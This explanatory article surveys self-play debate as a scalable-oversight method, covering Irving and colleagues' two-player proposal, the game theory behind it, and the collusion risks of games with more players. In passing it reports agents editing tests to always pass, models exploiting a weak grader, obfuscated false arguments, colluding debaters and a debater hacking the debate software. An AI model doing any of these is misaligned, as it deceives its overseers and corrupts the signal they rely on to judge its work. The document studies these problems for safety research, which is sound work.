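# Self-play schemes for training AI systems to answer truthfully: two-player debate and games with more players

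## Self-play, judges and the two-player debate game

A self-play scheme trains an AI system by having copies of it play a game with or against one another, and the outcome of the game determines the reward. Programs that play Go and chess better than any human learned this way. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have tried to apply the method to question answering by designing games that a truthful player should win. The best-known is two-player debate, in which two copies of a model argue over a question and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

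### Answers that nobody can grade

Reinforcement learning grades a system's attempts and makes highly graded behaviour more likely, so something has to produce the grade. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are to grade. In the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a human can show the system what to do and the system can imitate it. In harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, no human can perform the task, but a human can still judge how well it was done. In the hardest, a human can neither produce the answer nor reliably recognise it, because the explanation is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle to spot.

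Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that human approval of each move could not have trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because some of its moves looked wrong to human experts. The same difficulty now arises in ordinary office work. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the full output of an autonomous AI agent is very hard even for an expert to judge, and agents exploit gaps in the grading. For example, in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, they often edit the tests to always pass. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of designing training methods that still work when the system knows or can do more than its supervisor.

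In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a weaker grader as their baseline. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a smaller model as the only grader, and used the reference answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned which wrong answers the grader would accept. Researchers call this reward hacking. In mathematics, they could grade with the reference answers instead, but open-ended research and summaries of very long documents have no reference answers.

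### From a game of Go to a debate

Irving and colleagues borrow their solution from Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, proposes a move that a novice cannot judge. The novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for its best countermove, ask the first copy for a reply, and go on until the game ends and somebody counts the score. The novice can see which side won without understanding the moves, and since both sides played strongly, the result is evidence about the proposed move.

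The same arrangement also works as training. Both sides run on the same network, so the learner always faces an opponent of about its own strength, and each improvement on one side puts pressure on the other to improve. A fixed opponent creates no such pressure. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat this opponent but then loses badly to a strong one.

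Debate, like self-play in Go, has two copies of a model play against each other, but a judge decides the winner instead of scoring rules. The opponent improves along with the learner, but the judge may not. The judge can also be wrong, unlike a count of stones.

In its simplest form the debate game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
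3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so one player can gain only what the other loses. The payoff rule turns the judge's verdict into a reward for each player. In the simplest version, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Kenton and colleagues instead sample the judge model eight times, then reward one debater with r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the other with 1 − r. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the constant does not change how either side should play.

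The judge also needs an instruction for picking a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. The judge learns little from this answer alone, since a better destination may exist. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge needs to let it continue even after first feeling sure. Bali may have seemed obvious after Bob's opening because the judge had forgotten about passports, and Alaska may have seemed obvious after Alice's objection because the judge did not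 know about the faster service.

Each statement in the debate attacks the one before it, so many relevant points never come up, such as Bali's nicer beaches or how warm Alaska is in summer. A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had dropped Alaska at her second turn and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. All the arguments and counterarguments on a question form a tree with far too many branches for a human to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

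Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. The question is how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number x, and the judge can test one number at a time for primality. Alice states the count up to x and the count up to x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part he disputes, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests. For numbers of n binary digits there are about 2ⁿ candidates, but the dispute takes only about n rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and one primality test. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

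In complexity theory terms, a debate between perfect players can convince a judge with modest computing power of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes.

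### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

There is no such proof for human judges and fuzzy questions, where the scheme relies on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose Alice gives a false answer. If Bob can find the flaw and get the judge to see it, Alice loses, and a model that loses whenever it lies should learn to stop lying. But if a well-made lie survives the best refutation, the game trains the model to lie well. Which of these happens has to be tested, and it may depend on the kind of question.

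Self-play could settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Kovařík and Carey make this hope precise by measuring how far an answer lies from the truth with a number τ, which is zero for a correct answer. They call a debate truth-promoting if equilibrium play can only end with an answer for which τ = 0, and ε-truth-promoting if τ can reach but never exceed some small ε.

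Alice and Bob choose what to argue and may both defend the same answer, unlike lawyers or members of a debating club, who argue the side they are given. Experimenters often change this rule and make one player lie, because if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy.

Irving and colleagues did so in their first test, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate game, two players who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one not, and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the games, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. This suggests that step 2 of the protocol helps the honest player. The test is an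 easy one for the central claim, though, because the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

Debate has worked less well in natural language. Irving later hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between humans over physics problems, before a judge who did not know the answer. He told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to build a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The central claim fails against them even when the judge is unbiased and competent, because refuting a lie requires an opponent who can find the error. Irving said in 2026 that the problem still had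 no good solution.

Even when the game's equilibrium is honest, training has to reach it and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses this neglected part of the theory and argues that learning should be central to any study of scalable oversight.

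The debates can all take place before anybody uses the system. Irving and colleagues note that at test time it suffices to stop after step 2, so a person who asks the trained model about vacations may simply get the answer "Alaska". By then, training has already rewarded answers that the model could defend in debate. OpenAI's announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes debate as a way to get a training signal, and acknowledges that training debaters takes more computation than training a model to answer directly. Debate also takes up human judges' time, so Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts. They expect that this model can be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

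### Five choices that fix a scheme

A self-play scheme has players, the moves they may make, the information each player sees, a payoff rule and a judge. Two-player debate is one way to choose these parts, and a designer could choose differently. Go and two versions of debate compare as follows.

| Choice | Self-play at Go | Debate in Irving and colleagues | Debate in Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
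| Players | Two copies of one network | Two debaters, usually copies of one model | One model in two roles, a solver and a critic |
| Moves | Placing stones | One answer each, then short statements in turn | A solution, a critique under a word limit, in some runs a rebuttal |
| What each sees | The whole board | The question and everything said so far | The question and the other side's visible text, but not its hidden reasoning |
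| Payoff rule | Win or loss | Win or loss | r for the solver, 1 − r for the critic |
| Judge | The rules of the game | A human | A smaller model that stays the same throughout training |

Kovařík and Carey give a more detailed list of what the designer of a debate chooses: the question and the permitted answers, the language of the debate, which statements are allowed at each point, when the debate ends, what the judge may check for itself, and the incentives. They also recommend treating the judge as part of the rules rather than as a player. A debate with two debaters and a judge is then a two-player game, and an n-player scheme is one with more than two separately rewarded players. A single model can act as more than one player. Kenton and colleagues train one network, but their game has two players because the network gets one reward as solver and an opposing reward as critic.

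Changing any one of the five can change what the debaters learn. Irving and colleagues consider letting the debaters speak simultaneously, to remove any advantage of going first. They also consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. In the 2018 game the judge is silent until the verdict. In July 2022, on the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said this was plainly wrong, because a judge needs to ask clarifying questions and say what it currently believes so that the debaters can clear up misunderstandings before the end.

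The effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges improved, but the effect on weaker language models ranged from significant gains to losses of accuracy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation from a study of five pairs of models on coding and logic puzzles. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the critic cannot find the error.

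Two other lines of work also use the terms debate and self-play but solve different problems. In one, which machine learning papers often call multi-agent debate, several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2023 paper in which copies of a language model were more often right when they debated until they converged on an answer. Such a discussion has no winner, and it improves a single answer while the model is in use without changing the model. It becomes a self-play scheme only if someone turns its outcome into a training reward.

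Debate is also related to self-play on tasks that a program can score, such as Go or the video game Dota 2. Kovařík and Carey remark that one can view a Go game as a debate in which every move asserts "my strategy is the better one". In such a game the most convincing player is always the correct one, because eloquence can't change the score. When the question is which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better, a compelling lie may beat the right answer. Judged debate is for questions of this second sort, and results from Go carry over to it only to the extent that the judge's verdict, like a Go score, can't be swayed by eloquence.

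### One scheme among many

Irving and colleagues knew of one alternative to debate, amplification, in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for the model to answer. They closed their paper by reasoning that if there were two such methods, there were likely more, and they asked readers to look for them.

Irving, by then leading a safety team at DeepMind, came back to this in an online forum, where a graduate student in mathematics had asked *What are the coolest topics in AI safety* for a pure mathematician. He replied no later than 13 May 2022, judging by the order of his posts on the forum. "Two-player debate is only one of many possible schemes using self-play," Irving wrote, and he suggested trying n-player schemes in particular. He reasoned that in a win-or-lose contest, a debater who is behind may try a risky lie, since a small chance of winning is better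 than none, and that more players might reduce this temptation. He added that the usual theory could not settle the matter, because it models the judge as a deterministic algorithm, and a lie is a gamble only if the judge's verdict is uncertain.

The suggestion is one sentence in a forum comment. It doesn't specify the number of players or the payoff rule, and a five-player debate that rewards only the top-ranked debater is a very different game from one in which several can win.

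## What two-player zero-sum games guarantee and what a third player removes

Adding players, as Irving suggests, would give up several mathematical guarantees that hold in two-player zero-sum games and few others. The case for two-player debate rests on four of them. The game has a single value, so how well each side can do is well defined. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so it does not matter which equilibrium training finds. One set of weights can play both sides, which keeps the opponents equally strong. Finally, neither debater gains by helping the other.

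### One value for the whole game

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose from a finite list of strategies. A table A gives Alice's payoff for every pair of choices, and Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. If Alice has to announce her choice first, Bob can pick the reply that is worst for her. In rock-paper-scissors, if she announces rock, Bob plays paper and wins. But if she announces only that she will choose at random, with probability one third for each option, Bob can do no better than break even on average.

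John von Neumann proved that in every such game a suitable random strategy removes the disadvantage of going first. Let x and y stand for the probabilities with which Alice and Bob choose their strategies, so that Alice's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The left side is what Alice can secure when she announces first, and the right side is what she gets when Bob does. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal, and this number is the value of the game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, proves the theorem by writing each player's problem as a linear program and showing that the two programs are duals, which always have the same optimum. It follows that each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium, and that a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial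 time.

Kovařík and Carey split a debate into the choice of answers and the argument that follows. For each pair of answers, the argument is a zero-sum game with a value that perfect players know in advance. Choosing answers is then a simple game whose payoffs are these values. The true answer is a safe choice if its value is at least zero against every rival answer.

The minimax theorem does not guarantee that optimal play leads to true answers. Kovařík and Carey show this with a toy game in which the true answer is a number that depends on many features of the world. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, and the judge updates correctly but will hear only N features from each side. If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate promotes the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on more, the game still has a value and optimal strategies,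 but the optimal answers can be wrong. The judge's final belief then depends on whether the debater arguing for a high number or the one arguing for a low number speaks first, and the optimal answers are all the numbers between those two beliefs.

### Equilibria that mix and match

A game can have many equilibria, and training may find any of them. This does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because if (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then so are (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose f is Alice's payoff, which Bob wants to make small. Then f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₂) because y₁ is Bob's best reply to x₁, and f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) because x₂ is Alice's best reply to y₂. Swapping the two equilibria gives f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₁) by the same argument. Together, these inequalities start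 and end at f(x₁, y₁), so all four payoffs are equal and neither player gains by deviating from (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁).

If two training runs each reach an equilibrium, a debater from one can therefore face a debater from the other, and neither will have learned the "wrong" equilibrium. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates between the two seats is also guaranteed at least to tie on average, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) call this unbeatability in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*.

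### One network in both seats

Debate needs opponents of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using one network for both debaters makes them equally strong, but one seat may still have an advantage. In the digit game of Irving and colleagues, the second player has the advantage because it can copy any winning plan of the first player's by ignoring the previous move. With six pixels and a liar who did not commit to a digit, the honest player won 81.5% of games when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank, with win rates of 90.4% and 87.4%. Designers can measure such an advantage and reduce it by having the debaters speak simultaneously, playing every debate twice with the seats swapped, or giving the disadvantaged side a few points, as Go does for the player who moves second.

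Using copies of one model also supports the claim that neither debater gains by helping the other. If Alice's reward is always the negative of Bob's, they have nothing to bargain over. But this requires the goals they learned in training to be opposed too. In the comments on Kovařík's post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, one reader imagined a judge who awards victory by pressing a button. During training, a finger touches the button whenever current flows under it, so one debater might learn to want the finger on the button and the other to want no current. Both could get what they want by persuading the human to cut the wire and then press the button. Two systems with exactly opposed goals could also cooperate if their beliefs differed, since each might expect to win the same bet. Kovařík replied that using copies of one model would rule out most of these cases.

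Irving and colleagues raise a related worry that Alice could hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he has no reason to do so once the hack succeeds. The premise therefore holds only while the rules stay in force.

### Whether training settles down

The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that a learner will reach it. Debaters can therefore still go through the training cycle in which they become honest, forget how to expose lies and then lose to a liar. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest opponent likewise moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never reaches the balanced strategy.

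A classical remedy is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1949. Each player makes the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average payoffs then converge to the value of the game. Roughgarden describes a smoother version in which players choose at random but favour the strategies that would have done best so far. If one player has m strategies and the other has n, their average strategies come within ε of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to log(n + m)/ε².

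For debate, the equivalent is to keep old debaters, including liars, in the pool of opponents so that an honest debater keeps facing lies. Irving and colleagues note that the first AlphaGo trained against such a pool, that its successors did not, and that a pool does not guarantee success. The theorems also apply only to the average of all the players from training, whereas a company would normally deploy the last one, which may still be partway round a cycle. Debate also has so many possible strategies that even the logarithm of their number is huge.

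So the cycle remains possible with two debaters, though theory offers a remedy. That remedy can fail when the game is not zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Roughgarden also presents a more recent proof by Babichenko and Rubinstein that, in general two-player games, no process can reliably and quickly reach even an approximate equilibrium if each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs.

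### How alternating moves reach PSPACE

The PSPACE result is another argument for two opposed players. It comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let n be the length of a question in bits.

- **P** holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.
- **NP** holds the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
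- **PSPACE** holds the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** holds the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, about 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- **NEXP** holds the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones before it. A result **relativizes** if it still holds when all the machines involved can query the same oracle, a black box whose workings they cannot inspect.

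Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs "true" or "false". If H answers a question q alone, the system can solve the problems in P. If a single model may first supply a supporting argument x, the answer is "yes" when H(q, x) is true for some x, and the system can solve the problems in NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only if "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y)" is true. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all", and each fixed number of turns gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, the debate can decide everything in PSPACE.

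It can't decide more than that, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins such a debate by trying every line of play one at a time and remembering only the current one.

Debate can settle the result of any computation that uses little memory, even one that runs for an exponentially long time. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point. If she is lying, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until the judge has only a single step to check. A run of 2ᵏ steps takes only k rounds.

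The prime-counting debate works in the same way. For example, Alice might claim there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. She says that four of them are below 8, which is true. Her total now requires three primes from 8 to 15, and Bob challenges that half.
2. She says that one prime lies between 8 and 11, also true. This leaves two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges those.
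3. She says that there is one in the pair 12 and 13, again true. That leaves one in the pair 14 and 15, which Bob challenges.
4. She concedes that 14 is not prime, so 15 has to be. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Each time, Alice told the truth about the half that Bob left alone and put the false count in the other half. Bob would have challenged whichever half she put it in.

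Nobody can write human judgment down as a program, so theorists often treat it as an oracle. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the debaters and the judge can all query a black box that returns the human verdict, and the aim is to ask it few questions. It therefore matters whether a result relativizes, meaning that it still holds when there is an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) compares halving with a method by Reingold and colleagues in which a single prover convinces the verifier. That method fails when there is an oracle because it relies on results about the inner structure of computations. Halving still works because the judge examines only one step. The judge needs a constant number of oracle questions however long the computation is, and its running time is nearly proportional to the memory the computation uses.

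*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge can decide the answer without reading the whole debate. The number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. The result also covers a slightly larger class, the problems solvable in polynomial space with a fixed hint for each question length.

Halving has two practical weaknesses. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. It also works only for deterministic processes. If Alice reports that a thousand coin flips all came up heads, Bob can challenge any single flip, but the judge will find heads on that flip plausible. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate a simulation that involves chance.

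Some schemes can in theory go beyond PSPACE. Some split one debater into several agents and reach NEXP, while others give the players unequal roles and reach EXP or even R, the class of all problems a computer can decide.

### What a third player removes

Three debaters lose these guarantees even if their rewards always add up to zero, because two of them can gain together at the third's expense. Roughgarden describes two friends choosing a restaurant. Alice prefers Italian and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone. Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if they meet at the Italian restaurant, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 2 if they meet at the Thai restaurant, and both get nothing if they eat apart. This game is not zero-sum, but it becomes zero-sum if we add a third player, Carol, who makes no choices and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two. Carol gets −3 when Alice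 and Bob meet and 0 when they don't, while Alice and Bob have exactly the same reasons to cooperate as before. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game in this way.

The restaurant game has three equilibria, in which both friends go to the Italian restaurant, both go to the Thai one, or each picks their own favourite with probability two thirds. In the third, they eat alone five times out of nine and average only 2/3 each, less than either would get by eating together at the other's favourite. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs differ between equilibria, and the players can't safely combine strategies from different ones. If Alice follows the Italian equilibrium and Bob the Thai one, both get nothing, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

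Finding an equilibrium is also harder with more than two players. Irving and colleagues correctly note that solving such games is in the class PPAD, compared with P for two-player zero-sum games. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) roughly defines PPAD as the class of search problems that must have a solution for the same combinatorial reason that every game has a Nash equilibrium. Researchers widely believe that the hardest of these, the PPAD-complete problems, have no efficient algorithm. The difficulty also arises in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), the first proof of PPAD-completeness covered games with four or more players, and others soon extended it to three. The paper then proved it for two.

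*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) has since covered the cases in between. In its games, the members of a team share one reward but choose their strategies independently.

| Game | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One player against one, zero-sum | P |
| A team of two or more against one player | CLS-complete (CLS is a class inside PPAD) |
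| Two teams of two or more | PPAD-complete |
| Two players whose rewards need not cancel | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players, zero-sum or not | PPAD-complete |

This table describes only the worst case for games small enough to write out in full, and a natural-language debate is too large for that, even with two debaters. The loss of a common value and of interchangeable strategies matters more for training, because it changes the possible outcomes of a successful run.

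Suppose three debaters, Alice, Bob and Carol, argue about a question with one true answer and one false one. The judge can't check their claims directly and adopts the answer that more debaters support. If all three agree, each gets 0. If two agree, those two get +1 and the third gets −2, so the rewards always add up to zero. Alice and Bob support the false answer and vouch for each other's claims, while Carol tells the truth and gets −2. Bob could expose Alice and make the truth win by two to one, but he would still get +1, so he has nothing to gain, whereas in two-player debate exposing a lie wins the debate. Carol can raise her reward from −2 to 0 by joining the lie. Once all three are lying, anyone who returns to the truth alone drops to −2, so the lie is an equilibrium. Universal honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason, and the rewards don't favour either one because both give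 every player 0.

This judge is unusually naive. A judge who weighs arguments and ignores endorsements would give Carol a chance to win with a good refutation. But a person who can't check a claim will often sensibly take a second expert's agreement as evidence, so two debaters who want to win have a strong incentive to agree with each other.

In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) analyses a more careful game of this kind, with two possible answers. Each of n agents, who all know the truth, commits to an answer after seeing the earlier commitments. The agents then give evidence for their own answers over many rounds, and the human adds it up, ignoring that the agents selected it. The human picks an answer and rewards a randomly chosen agent who gave it. The game has two small parameters: whether the truth is slightly easier or harder to support than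 the falsehood, and whether the agents slightly prefer the human to be right or wrong.

If the truth is slightly easier to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, all of them answer truthfully when n is even and falsely when n is odd. With two agents, a split vote goes to the truth, so a liar loses to an honest opponent. With three agents, there are no ties. The last agent can decide a split vote either way for the same share of the prize, as Bob could, so it follows its slight preference and misleads the human. The earlier agents foresee this and lie as well. The result reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, so two agents both lie and three all tell the truth.

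Adding a third debater can therefore change whether a debate works, for better or worse, and the designer would need to know the agents' leanings to predict which will happen. But the model is narrow because agents can only add support for their own answers. It leaves out refutation, on which debate mainly depends.

### The same method with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy can be used to test how self-play copes with more players. Seven players fight for control of Europe. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually succeeds only with support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that the game's design makes it impossible to win without help. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they must form alliances through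 their moves alone. A popular variant keeps the map and rules but has only two players, France and Austria.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA on both versions of Diplomacy by self-play, without using any human games as training data. In the two-player variant it beat top human players, averaging a score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck.

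In the seven-player game, a player as strong as the other six would average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%. One copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, but SearchBot had learned a different way of playing. Bakhtin and colleagues then repeated DORA's training with a different random seed. One DORA from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first. The two runs had apparently reached incompatible equilibria, which could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

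Starting from human play helped. A version that learned from human games before training by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but it still scored only 3.2% against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related method that penalises a program during training for moving too far from human play. Language models start from human text, so a debate among several of them might also begin near human conventions, though nothing guarantees it would stay there.

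The two-player result also has a weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate program solely to beat the two-player DORA, and it won 90.5% of the games. An equilibrium strategy would not lose that often. Self-play produced a player that was stronger than the best humans but still fell far short of the guarantee, so debaters trained by self-play may likewise be strong overall and have exploitable gaps.

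Programs can still play well in games with more than two players. Ganzfried and colleagues wrote a program for a simplified three-player poker, which has infinitely many equilibria. The program played one that earlier work had singled out as robust, and it finished first against ten programs from a class project, although no theorem guaranteed this. A self-play program has also beaten human experts at multiplayer poker. Anthony and colleagues explain that poker is the easier case because its rules forbid collusion and players often fold early until only two remain. An n-player debate is closer to Diplomacy if debaters can win together by endorsing one another, and closer to poker if the payoff rule and the judge leave them nothing to gain from an ally.

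### Whether both debaters may win

The same trouble can arise with only two debaters if the payoff rule lets both win or both lose. Irving and colleagues rejected such a rule, although rewarding both sides for honesty seems safer than training a system to be as convincing as possible, which sounds like training it to deceive. Nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply in advance, so the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but all false. Debate relies on Alice having a reason to point out the flaws in Bob's arguments.

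Kovařík argues this with an example in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it will only confuse the judge. One way to fill in the numbers is to start from an even debate and suppose that, whenever the judge is not confused, the objection raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The debater then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% of the time and confuses the judge 10% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0, the objection has an expected value of +0.09, and the debater should raise it. If, to encourage clarity, the rules give both sides −1 for an inconclusive debate, the expected value is −0.01, and the debater does better by not mentioning the fatal flaw.

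Kovařík concludes that whenever the total reward can vary, each debater has to weigh exposing the other's flaws against keeping the total high. The same trade-off arises in zero-sum games with three or more players, since any two of them can raise their joint reward at the expense of the rest.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. It proposes that the judge score each statement during the debate. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gets +1, and the debater who made that statement gets −2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. After each statement, the debate stops with probability p.

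The penalty is larger than the prize to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a debater answers a true statement with a plausible lie and expects the opponent to expose it unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p. With a penalty of −1, the lie earns 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always positive, so the debater always does better to try for the last word. With a penalty of −2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half, so the debater then does better to concede. In ordinary debate, a losing debater has no reason to concede while any chance of winning remains.

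The essay acknowledges problems with its proposal. Honesty is an equilibrium, but perhaps not the only one. If every argument has some reply that fools the judge, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain 1 by costing the other 2. A wary debater may then resign before pointing out a real lie. By the essay's rough estimate, training would drift towards honesty only if lying were more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Honest debaters also concede at once, so they get little practice answering lies, which brings back the cycle in which debaters forget how to catch them.

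The essay claims that its scheme, unlike ordinary debate, could be combined with a direct penalty for lies, for instance if researchers learned to detect them inside the network. It argues that a zero-sum game always needs one dishonest player. But the 2018 proposal allows both debaters to defend the same answer, though the loser of such a debate still has a motive to attack true statements.

After a discussion in the comments, the essay's author added a note conceding that the essay gives little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. The scoring was supposed to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. But if a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule, so the scheme has to assume that such replies are at least hard to find during training.

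## Why a losing debater takes risks

When a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the margin of victory doesn't matter. A debater who loses narrowly gets the same score as one whom the judge has caught in an absurd lie. A debater who expects to lose anyway can therefore try something wild without risking a worse score.

Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind. That player may start a large fight, which lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of winning. The risk makes sense because a loss by forty points counts the same as a loss by two. Choosing a risky move for this reason is called playing for variance.

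A losing debater may take a risk by lying. Suppose Bob is still arguing for Bali, and Alice points out that the trip starts in ten days, too soon even for expedited passport service. Bob has no good answer. He could admit it and lose, or he could claim that Indonesia now admits visitors who carry only a driving licence. If Alice can show that this is false, Bob loses, as he would have anyway, but if she can't, he may win.

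Taking risks can also lead to more truthful answers. A debater who is behind might search for a subtle point that probably leads nowhere but could decide the debate, such as the existence of an emergency office that issues same-day passports. Irving and colleagues consider this a possible benefit, and a payoff rule that discourages all risk would also discourage this kind of search.

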